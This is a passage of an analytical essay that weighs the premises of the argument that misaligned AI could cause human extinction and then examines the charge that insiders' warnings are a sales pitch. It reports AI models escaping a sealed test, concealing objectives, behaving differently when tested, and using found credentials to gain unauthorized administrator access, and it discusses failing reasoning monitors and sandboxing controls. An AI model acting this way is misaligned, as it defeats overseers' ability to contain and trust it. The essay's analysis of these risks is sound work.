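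Bensinger and colleagues use the board game Go to argue that AI will surpass the human level. Within about a year, computers went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most of life lacks, so the example gives their argument only limited support. But few of Coxon's critics argue that AI will stop at the human level, and most of their disagreement is about how fast it will advance.

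The case for speed became stronger in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's figure that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Three days of running tests may still be worth less than one good idea about what to test. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). In it, he recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a post also called *An Alien Mind*, summarizes Pachocki as expecting recursive self-improvement in a few years, judging by internal results.

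The year's progress has led some people to expect superintelligence sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon match the best human AI researchers and then make a great deal of progress in a single year. As evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research dramatically, he cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months embedded at Anthropic.

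The researcher Ege Erdil is less sure, and his doubts deserve more weight than most because he accepts so much else. In a November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

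Erdil has long argued that AI research needs scarce computing power as well as ideas. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the work would go only twice as fast, since the waiting would remain. The general formula is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that AI accelerates and s is how many times faster that share becomes. With p at 0.9, even an infinite s gives only a factor of ten. A tenfold speedup would still be extraordinary, so a lot depends on how large p is, and on whether AI can also find ways to learn more from each experiment.

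Erdil's position does not justify ignoring Coxon. A 20 percent chance within about two years is high for something this drastic, and according to Patel, the two debaters agreed that their views were not hugely different and that civilization needs a plan either way. However, a median of 2040 falls outside Hubinger's ten-year window, which lowers the first factor in Hubinger's product.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also concedes to the skeptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, a point he says he has been making for a year and a half. To make his forecast, he asks what progress in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, implies for AI research. Parts of AI research look similar, since researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model predict text better.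 The choice of which question to ask is harder to grade, so progress in mathematics is a weaker guide to it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the whole scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, rather than as "akin to a separate species." Such technologies take decades to transform societies because companies, laws and habits have to change around them. On this view, a model can be highly capable in the laboratory for years before it has much power in the outside world.

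The essay is a weaker argument against premise 1 than it looks. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. So he describes what happens if premise 1 is false, but leaves open whether it is. Both texts appeared before Coxon resigned, and neither is a response to him.

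Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more definite that no explosion is imminent. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the question deserves so much attention. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centers on an intelligence explosion. He has a point, because premise 1 requires only that very capable AI arrive soon, and ordinary progress could produce it if that progress were fast enough.

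Philip Ball would object to the word "arrives." His October essay for Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and sold the public a story in which technical advance is practically a law of nature. He thinks the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger lies in this framing and has little to do with probabilities. His complaint is therefore mostly about why people believe the premises, and in particular why they trust those who build the technology. He makes one sound objection to premise 1 itself, which is that a superintelligence will not simply appear, because someone has to decide to build it and someone else has to pay for it. But Coxon also believes this, since he would have had no reason to ask governments to slow AI progress if it were a law of nature.

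### Goals of its own

In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour disputes premise 2. He writes that a large language model has no more internal goals than "a thermostat or a motion detector does." He describes it as a fixed function that runs again each time someone uses it, with no inner life and no active existence between uses. In his view, any goals it seems to have are human purposes passively reflected in its design.

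Seymour accepts that researchers talk about models as if they had goals. Philosophers call this the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as though it wanted something because doing so predicts its behavior. A person might say, for example, that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. Seymour says such talk describes a regularity in how an engineered object behaves, not a cause of that behavior. Bostrom's argument, however, requires a misaligned goal that can cause further goals, such as self-preservation or control of resources. Seymour thinks the warnings exploit the slip from the harmless sense of "goal" to the alarming one.

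Seymour's argument is better than the usual remark that a chatbot is only autocomplete, but it is wrong to reject the step that a system with no inner life can acquire intermediate aims nobody gave it. A chess program is also a fixed function with no inner life, yet it will take its opponent's queen, and if the opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. Programs that learned chess only by playing themselves also came to play for control of the center of the board, though nobody told them to, because controlling the center helps to win.

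The extinction argument requires a system that selects actions by their likely effects and changes course when it meets an obstacle. A thermostat, by contrast, does not look for another way to heat the room if someone holds its switch down. A system that does adapt is equally dangerous to the people in its way whether or not it "really" wants anything. It is also little reassurance that the model is a fixed function, because an AI agent runs the model repeatedly and feeds it notes from earlier steps, so a plan can persist in the notes even if nothing persists in the model.

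The claim that a model's goals are only its makers' purposes also fits poorly with the incident Coxon raised on CNN. According to Ball, the engineers meant to test the model in a sealed environment, but it went against their instructions and got out. Premise 2 requires only that a model behave in ways that its makers never intended and that work against their instructions. Seymour could reply, perhaps rightly, that this behavior was just another product of the model's training, but it would still meet that requirement.

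The remaining part of his objection concerns how deep and stable such tendencies are. A campaign against humanity would require many copies of a system to pursue the same aim for months or years across many kinds of work, and one escape from a test falls far short of that.

Ball objects to the same vocabulary on moral grounds. He says the press misdirected responsibility by reporting that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue," and that an outside report on the incident was full of AI "coordinators" and "recruiters" but did not hold the company to any norms. He is right about the effect, but a dog's owner is responsible for a bite whether or not the dog meant it. One can likewise hold OpenAI responsible and still believe that its models pursue goals.

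### The wrong goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted premise 3 for years. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways to achieve goals and does not itself produce goals, least of all a wish to dominate. He also found it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet stupid enough to wreck the world by misunderstanding an instruction. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same point about domination in 2019.

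People who believe in the risk reply that nobody needs to give a machine a wish for power, because power is useful for almost any goal. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that most of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Believers also accept that a superintelligence would surely understand what its makers meant. They worry that it might pursue something else anyway, as a con artist does when he understands his victim's wishes.

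Training shapes a language model's goals imprecisely, because developers do not write the goals in directly. They have the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust billions of numbers so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. This strengthens whatever earned the score. Often that is doing the job well, but when the grader makes mistakes, it can be looking good to the grader without doing the job well. Christiano described this worry in Toronto in November. It is also part of what Pachocki means when he calls AI "grown more than designed."

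Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how relevant it is that current AI systems are mostly pretty nice. An optimist expects stronger systems to be nice too, though imperfectly. A pessimist answers that good behavior under supervision is weak evidence of how a system will behave without it. Both views are defensible, but almost no observation could count against the pessimist's until it was too late to matter.

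Read literally, premise 3 is close to certain, since an OpenAI model has already defied its engineers' instructions. But the extinction argument depends on the much stronger claim that an AI would have a goal that conflicts with human survival once a vastly more capable system pursues it. An escape from a test is weak evidence for that claim.

### Noticing, and pulling the plug

Several critics base their case against premise 4 on the fact that computers can be switched off. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that in the OpenAI incident, the usual safeguards against hacking were off and the engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball reports her view that the operators could have switched the model off at any time, "had they been paying attention."

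That condition amounts to accepting half of premise 4, which says that people either fail to notice the problem or fail to correct it. In Mitchell's account, they failed to notice. She blames the company's poor security rather than a cunning machine, which seems right, but the extinction argument works just as well if people are careless.

*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay, argues more broadly that being unable to explain a model does not mean being unable to control it, because people choose the data, set the objective and decide when training starts and stops. Medicine supports this argument, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They could do so because they could observe its effects on patients, and those effects are the same whether or not a doctor is watching. AI developers can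 no longer assume that their models will behave the same way when observed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

The same commentary objects to Pachocki's plan to build an automated AI researcher to work on alignment, because he would be relying on a system nobody understands to work out how such systems can be understood. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out as they work. Yet Pachocki concedes that the reliability of this monitoring is "progressively diminishing," and that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes him. The commentary admits that scientists have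 used poorly understood tools before, so the plan isn't hopeless. But if its objection is right, premise 4 becomes more likely, which is odd for an article that urges China not to be scared by calls for a slowdown.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger here than on premise 1. They treat control as an engineering problem, to be handled with methods that already keep other dangerous systems in check. These are limiting a system's access to what its task requires, monitoring it, and building in fail-safes. They add that a system which badly misread its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

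This would catch an incompetent system, but it might miss one that did small jobs well and went wrong only when the stakes changed. A model that can distinguish a test from real use is closer to being such a system.

The International AI Safety Report concludes that today's systems cannot cause a loss of control. It came out in February, before the year's strongest models, but nothing since has overturned that conclusion. Axios lists what would have to improve first, including long-term autonomous planning, access to real-world systems and the ability to resist a shutdown. Evaluators can measure each of these from one model to the next.

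Noticing a problem helps only if someone then acts on it. According to Mowshowitz, Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but also that one company acting alone is not enough. A firm that stops while its rivals continue corrects only its own model. Premise 4 fails only if every frontier developer catches its mistakes or something stops the ones that don't.

### Everyone

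*AI 2027* illustrates what premise 5 requires if the first four premises hold. In one of its endings, a superintelligence appears to be aligned and presides over the end of poverty and cures for most diseases. It covers the land with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it kills the people still in its way, including the last survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker (2026) quotes the passage under the heading "Really? Really?" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

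Pinker was continuing a quarrel with the blogger Scott Alexander, another co-author of the scenario, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, and Pinker declined. Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

Survivors in submarines are a real difficulty for the claim that misaligned AI could cause extinction, though incredulity alone is not an argument against it. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require killing more than 99.9999 percent. Gary Marcus, who knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everybody, disagrees with Hubinger on this point.

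*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organization RAND, considers whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate damage to the climate. They found that extinction by any of these means would be immensely difficult to bring about, because people are numerous, scattered and adaptable, but they could not rule it out. An AI system would need the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to win human help and conceal what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

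The study supports the critics, but less than it first appears to, because anyone who accepts premises 1 to 4 has already accepted much of its list. A superintelligence with a goal hostile to human survival, which people have failed to correct, meets the requirement for an objective and probably the one for concealment. The remaining requirements are physical, since computers need power stations, chip factories and repair crews, all of which currently depend on people. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to control robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. Running the world's industry without human labor would be much harder, and an AI that killed its maintainers too early would soon stop working.

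Believers have two answers. First, an AI could cause extinction without aiming to, although the RAND list assumes extinction is the objective. People have unintentionally driven many species extinct by taking over their habitat, and the factories in *AI 2027* suggest the same process. Second, a system that had permanently escaped control would not have to cause extinction within a decade. Both answers are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile with a deadline. Slow displacement by a machine economy is easier to imagine than a sudden massacre, but harder to fit in before the end of the 2030s, let alone the end of this decade.

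This premise seems the weakest of the five within Hubinger's ten-year timeframe. It would also be the least reassuring one to find false, because the alternatives to extinction include the deaths of billions of people and a permanent loss of control over the future.

### Multiplying the premises

To get the probability of the whole chain, multiply the five probabilities together:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

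| Probability of each premise | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% |

Two people whose judgments don't differ by very much on any single step can reach very different estimates of the chance of extinction. The estimate is one in three if each step is considered quite likely, and one in 400 if each is considered somewhat unlikely. The probabilities of the five steps would have to average about 0.63 to reach Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent.

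Multiplying the figures works only if each one assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Someone who gives premise 4 a low figure because they think superintelligence is a long way off is counting that doubt twice, since it already belongs under premise 1. The figure for premise 4 should estimate how likely people are to miss or mishandle the problem, assuming there is a system far more capable than they are, with goals that nobody intended.

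For example, suppose the industry is equally likely to be careful or careless. Premises 3 and 4 each have a probability of 0.3 if it is careful and 0.9 if it is careless, so each averages 0.6. Multiplying those averages gives 0.36, but the correct probability that both premises are true is the average of 0.09 and 0.81, which is 0.45. The figure is higher because the premises tend to be true together. If premise 3 is true, the industry is probably careless, which raises the probability of premise 4 from 0.6 to 0.75. Dependence can also have the opposite effect. If unintended goals usually show up as crude misbehavior that any test would catch, then premise 3 makes premise 4 less likely.

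Nate Silver, the election forecaster, made a well-known mistake of this sort in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 percent. But a candidate who has survived four stages is plainly stronger than he looked at the start, so the later probabilities should have been higher. Splitting an argument into many steps and giving each a modest-sounding probability can make almost anything look improbable.

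The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the method more carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave six conditional premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his overall estimate above 10 percent. His last premise required only an existential catastrophe, such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, so his figure is not an estimate of the risk of extinction.

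The product of these probabilities also covers only one route to extinction. Axios distinguishes the danger of losing control of AI from the danger of people using it as a weapon. The second doesn't require misaligned goals, so its probability would have to be added.

Finally, the total doesn't show which premises a person doubts, and that matters a good deal for policy. Someone might give the first four premises a probability of 0.9 each but, persuaded by Marcus and RAND, give the fifth only 0.05. This person would put the chance of extinction by this route at about 3 percent, well below Hubinger's figure, but the chance that a misaligned superintelligence escapes correction and leaves survivors at 62 percent.

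## The charge that the warning is a sales pitch

Someone who rejects one of the five premises still has to explain why people who build AI keep repeating the conclusion. Many critics answer that those people have something to sell. Coxon anticipated this charge, which is presumably why he insisted his warning was not a marketing stunt.

Critics who call the warning a sales pitch make three different accusations, and they often shift from one to another. The harshest is that the speakers are lying to raise their companies' valuations. A milder one is that they mean what they say, but that voicing their fear also advertises the product. The third is that they want regulation that would shut out their rivals. Only the first contradicts the claim that the speakers believe their own warning, because a frightened person can advertise a product without meaning to and can favor rules that happen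 to suit an employer.

### Lying to raise the price

The Daily Wire comes closest to accusing Coxon of lying. Its writer calls the resignation "an op" and suggests that Coxon may have been trying to make AI seem powerful by making it sound dangerous. The writer also acknowledges that this would be an odd way to sell anything, comparing it to Taco Bell announcing a new burrito by explaining what it will do to your intestines.

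The timing does look convenient. On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an early step toward selling shares to the public. When Coxon resigned three months later, anyone who owned part of the company had a reason to want investors excited.

Coxon had just given up his Anthropic shares. He told Axios that employees must stay six months before their shares vest, and he left after four. If he had stayed and kept quiet for two more months, he would have earned stock in a company about to go public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still holds equity in OpenAI, and The Daily Wire is right that the public doesn't know how much. But his public statements would be an odd way to raise its value. He accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives,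 told WIRED that its main rival was far more responsible, and suggested a temporary ban on improving models.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks can't use this defense, since they still work at Anthropic and presumably gain if it prospers. Hubinger has a second interest, because people who work on a danger usually gain standing when others take it seriously. But telling the public that your employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence is an odd way to promote its stock, and it led David Sacks, a presidential adviser, to say the listing should wait for an investigation.

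Two days after the resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the affair as a problem for Anthropic's lawyers. Its mock prospectus includes a warning that employees might "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday." US law does restrict how a company may promote itself while it prepares to sell shares, and in 2004 Google ended up attaching a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus for this reason. A company that wanted to plant a story could have chosen a month when publicity carried less legal risk.

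### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document in which it asks investors for money. It is a fairly direct test of whether the company uses warnings of extinction to sell itself.

In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company acknowledges that people hold this concern even "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. It also doubts that the entire insurance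 industry could cover the worst accidents.

Some of the disclosures are more concrete. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

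Ninety-three of the 335 pages deal with risks. Mills puts that section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing that took Meta public. The length means little, though, because the section also covers the company's fight with the Pentagon, local opposition to data centers and its dependence on a few large customers. The mention of extinction also doesn't show that Anthropic's executives consider it likely. The law requires companies to disclose material risks, and a company that has warned its shareholders about something is harder to sue when it happens, so lawyers tend to include everything.

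In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, "downplaying the danger quite a lot" so as to sound like a normal business. If talk of extinction sold shares, one would expect Anthropic to dwell on it. Mowshowitz has long worried about extinction and would like louder warnings, so he may be hard to satisfy. But his account fits Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears in public, and it fits badly with the idea that they invent them.

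Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by emphasizing safety. In their letter to investors, the founders also link risk and potential, writing that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good."

Both readings can be right. Anthropic sells carefulness, and nobody pays extra for carefulness with a harmless product. Volvo has sold cars on safety for decades because buyers know that cars crash. But Volvo would not profit if one of its engineers announced that its next model had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on the road, including people who drive other brands. A moderate, manageable danger helps Anthropic's pitch, but Hubinger described a danger that the company does not yet know how to manage.

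### Jensen Huang's suspicions

Huang has made the best-known attack on the speakers' motives. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity "because the industry is getting ready to launch some products," as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked.

A sales motive might explain some of the talk about hacking, just as a lock company benefits when its customers fear burglars. But it doesn't explain the talk of extinction, because a company gains nothing from customers who expect to die.

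Ten days later, Huang went further in a CBS interview that Hong (2026) describes in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. He said that such claims made no sense coming from the people who were making them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons." In the same answer he said, "I don't know what their motives are." So he was inferring a hidden motive because he could not think of an honest one, rather than reporting anything he had learned about Amodei or Altman.

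Huang's own interests are easier to identify, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models, and a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. On 28 September, 18 days after he spoke at Goldman Sachs, Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which is supposed to stop AI agents from exceeding their authority. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes its two parts. OpenShell confines an agent to an isolated environment with restricted access to files, networks and credentials. Sentry monitors the agent from outside, on Nvidia's own data processing units, and quarantines it if it tries to get out. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face, the data platform Coxon had mentioned on CNN.

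Anthropic's plans to sell something don't show that its employees are making up the danger. The reasoning Huang used at Goldman Sachs would also make Nvidia's launch grounds for suspecting that Nvidia had created the problem. That suspicion would be silly, because the breach happened and a product that prevents the next one would be useful.

Hong also points out that Nvidia can profit either way, because rapid AI development and extra security against rogue agents both sell chips. We learn very little about an opinion from the speaker's business interests if almost any opinion would serve those interests. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book," meaning promoting what he stands to profit from, but that he also seemed to be a genuine techno-optimist. That seems fair, and critics of Anthropic could give Hubinger the same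 credit for sincerity.

### When a motive matters

Asbestos causes cancer, and a firm that removes it makes money when people believe that. The firm's financial interest is a reason to check what it tells you about your ceiling, but it isn't evidence about whether asbestos is dangerous.

Motive matters when you have to take someone's word, because it affects how strongly the words count as evidence of belief. Suppose a researcher with nothing to gain would warn the public with a probability of 0.3 if she believed in the danger, and 0.03 if she did not. Her warning then multiplies the odds that she is sincere by ten. Suppose an executive with shares to sell would give the warning with a probability of 0.5 if he believed it and 0.25 if he didn't. His warning only doubles the odds. Starting from even odds, a listener should end up about 91 percent sure that the researcher is sincere and 67 percent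 sure about the executive. (The figures are invented, but the gap between the two speakers is realistic.)

A strong enough motive can push the multiplier down to one, which makes the warning worthless as testimony. Even then, the warning isn't evidence that the speaker is lying unless he would be more likely to give it when he disbelieved it than when he believed it.

Coxon lost money by speaking when he did, so his testimony about what his colleagues believe deserves more weight than most. Amodei has much more to gain from investors' expectations. Ortutay recalls Amodei's September warning that in six months to a year AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. That prediction is also a forecast of how powerful his industry's products will soon be, and he made it weeks before Anthropic offered its shares to the public. It's reasonable to give it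 less weight until someone outside the company can test the capability.

None of this does much for the risk claim in either direction, since sincere people can still be wrong.

### Fear that advertises

The more careful critics don't accuse anyone of lying. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin, says he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say in good faith." He calls their warnings criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype."

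In rough outline, a company announces that its product will transform the world, and a critic believes the announcement but describes the transformation as a nightmare. The warning frightens readers, but it also adds to the company's hype by convincing them that the product is as powerful as the company said.

Vinsel had mainly outsiders in mind. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 text in which he scolds progressive academics for studying newly fashionable technologies instead of those already hurting people. Well before Coxon resigned, Vinsel appeared on a Vice podcast that applied the term "criti-hype" to AI and other technologies. The term fits Coxon less well than it fits a professor who takes a startup's press release at face value, because Coxon spent three years training the models and could see for himself what they could do.

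A more basic difficulty is that calling a warning criti-hype, or criticism that feeds on hype, assumes that AI is much less powerful than its makers say. If the company's claims are accurate, the warning is just criticism. Seymour therefore has to establish separately that the claims are exaggerated, and he tries to by arguing that models have no goals of their own. The label adds nothing to that argument, and it becomes harder to defend as AI systems solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

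Seymour asks why a senior employee would make an "officially sanctioned, even approved" statement about extinction, but that description seems wrong. Hubinger gave his estimate as a personal opinion, and Marks stressed that he was not speaking for the company. Anthropic tolerated the posts, but that is different from commissioning them.

Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, makes a similar case without the new vocabulary in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He thinks the warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not." He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilization. He jokes that such a machine "can surely handle some work emails."

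Serazio's main precedent is the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training more powerful models. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, but no pause followed, and investors went on to put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. This shows that talk of catastrophe did not scare investors away, but it's much weaker evidence that the talk attracted them. The models also improved enormously over those three and a half years, which alone would explain a lot of the investment.

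Serazio's own research is evidence against the charge. He studied more than seventy AI commercials from recent years and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The ads he describes offer AI as a way to organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. If AI companies thought that warnings of extinction sold their products, some would presumably have used them in ads by now.

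Companies also have better ways to advertise how powerful their models are. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement made a model look extremely capable without suggesting that anyone would die. And if predictions of doom reliably raised valuations, it's hard to see why Huang, who heads the world's most valuable company, spends so much time rejecting them. He told Axios in July that the idea was "complete nonsense."

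The part of this charge that holds up concerns who gets heard. Investors who expect AI to change everything tend to fund founders who expect the same, and those founders tend to hire people who agree with them. Many of these hires will sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone, because believing in its power is nearly a requirement for joining the industry. Ball suggests something like this when he writes that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves." On this account nobody is lying, but agreement among the builders is weaker evidence than it looks because they did not reach their views independently.

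### Rules that shut out rivals

The remaining accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that should restrain them. Critics were making it long before Coxon's warning. In 2023 the heads of the leading labs signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* suggested that their motive might be strategic, since regulation could benefit established companies.

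The economic reasoning behind the suspicion is sound. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A rule that cost every AI developer $50 million a year would barely affect Anthropic but would put most startups out of business.

The Daily Wire argues that Coxon's resignation was meant to help Anthropic, which it says was falling behind and wanted the government to eliminate its competitors. It notes that OpenAI had released a strong new model about a week earlier. As evidence of coordination, it cites researcher Parker Thayer's finding that officers of three groups campaigning for AI regulation reposted Coxon within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and a leading investor in Anthropic. The grants were more than $2.5 million to the AI Futures Project since 2024, $516,000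 to Encode AI in 2025, and $2 million to an affiliate of the AI Policy Network.

The money is worth knowing about, but it is weak evidence of coordination. Tallinn funds much of the advocacy on AI risk, so almost any three advocates who reposted Coxon might have had Tallinn's support. People who work on AI risk for a living would also probably notice a Wall Street Journal story about it within minutes. Coxon had clearly planned his publicity with the Journal, as most whistleblowers with an exclusive do. He told Fox News that he had not coordinated with any third party, and The Daily Wire offers no document or witness to contradict him.

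His proposal would also have served Anthropic poorly. A ban on improving models would restrict the leading labs most, and if Anthropic really had fallen into second place, the ban would keep it there.

Huang accuses the labs of nearly the opposite. "They're actually not asking for more laws," he told CBS. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He may have meant antitrust law, since rivals who agree to slow down together could look like a cartel, and Anthropic has asked for a "lawful" way to coordinate. If so, he has found a real problem, because an exemption that lets a few companies agree on how fast to develop AI could also let them agree on prices.

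These complaints about more law and less law can both be right, provided they concern different proposals. A license that costs millions protects incumbents. A rule that applies only to the very largest training runs mostly burdens them. Whether a proposal is an attempt at capture therefore depends on its text, and a critic can read the text without first settling whether the people who support it are afraid of extinction. (Whether regulation born of fear would do more harm than AI is a separate argument.)

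### Why do they keep building it?

Huang thought the warnings made no sense coming from the labs, and many people who dislike Nvidia agree with him on that. Axios observed that Coxon's posts left lawmakers, investors and ordinary people asking why anyone would race toward a technology that its own builders think could destroy them.

Cal Newport had made the complaint in full three months earlier. His *Dear AI Companies* asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a report that says its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" car companies exist. Newport was mocking Anthropic's June report on recursive self-improvement, and he calls the genre "doom trolling."

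Newport then argues that the companies are behaving monstrously whether or not they believe their products might cause such harm. If they believe it, the only moral response is to stop at once and use everything they have to stop the other labs too. If they do not, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states the first half of that dilemma in its headline. The magazine also asks everyone else why society gives "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future. That is the better question, because a company's sincere fear of its product would not entitle it to take the risk on other people's behalf without their permission.

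Ford can protect its customers by no longer making a dangerous truck, but Anthropic's customers would still die with everyone else if Anthropic stopped and another company built a misaligned superintelligence. The labs' defense depends on this difference, which the Ford comparison leaves out. Newport's dilemma therefore omits the possibility that the companies believe in the danger and also believe that stopping alone would not reduce it. That belief may be wrong or self-serving, but it is neither cynical nor incoherent.

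By September Newport had changed his explanation. Responding to Hubinger and Marks, he assumed they meant what they said and tried to identify the machines they feared. He described an AI agent as a simple loop in which a program sends a language model its goal and current state, asks what to do next, carries out the answer, updates its record of the state, and starts again. Millions of programmers use such agents safely every day. He thinks the trouble comes from agents that have hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few or no checks on what they may do, and days to run without supervision. The companies could stop developing those agents, he says, with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue."

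He thinks profit can't explain why they continue, so he blames ideology: a Silicon Valley faith that superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. This is a serious accusation, but it contradicts the sales-pitch theory, because people who act "outside market interest" are not trying to raise the share price.

He is probably too optimistic about the revenue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop," meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors it will lose to rivals without it. Recursive self-improvement requires agents that do long stretches of research with little supervision. Banning today's most reckless agents would also address only part of Hubinger's fear, which is mainly about future systems.

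Even if people's conduct flatly contradicted their warning, that would not make the warning false. A doctor who smokes is still right about cigarettes. Her smoking might raise doubts about how strongly she believes her advice, but mostly it shows that quitting is hard. The charge of inconsistency supports Coxon's claim about conduct much more than it weakens the claim about risk.

### "Someone worse would do it"

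The labs answer that less careful developers would take the lead if they stopped. Marks gave this as one reason they don't stop, alongside commercial incentives. Seymour writes, more sharply, that "the risk is the justification."

The answer can be tested by its implications. Suppose one of two labs is more careful than the other, and the chance of catastrophe depends on which of them race. The percentages are invented.

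| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful lab stops | 1% | 12% |
| Careful lab races | 6% | 10% |

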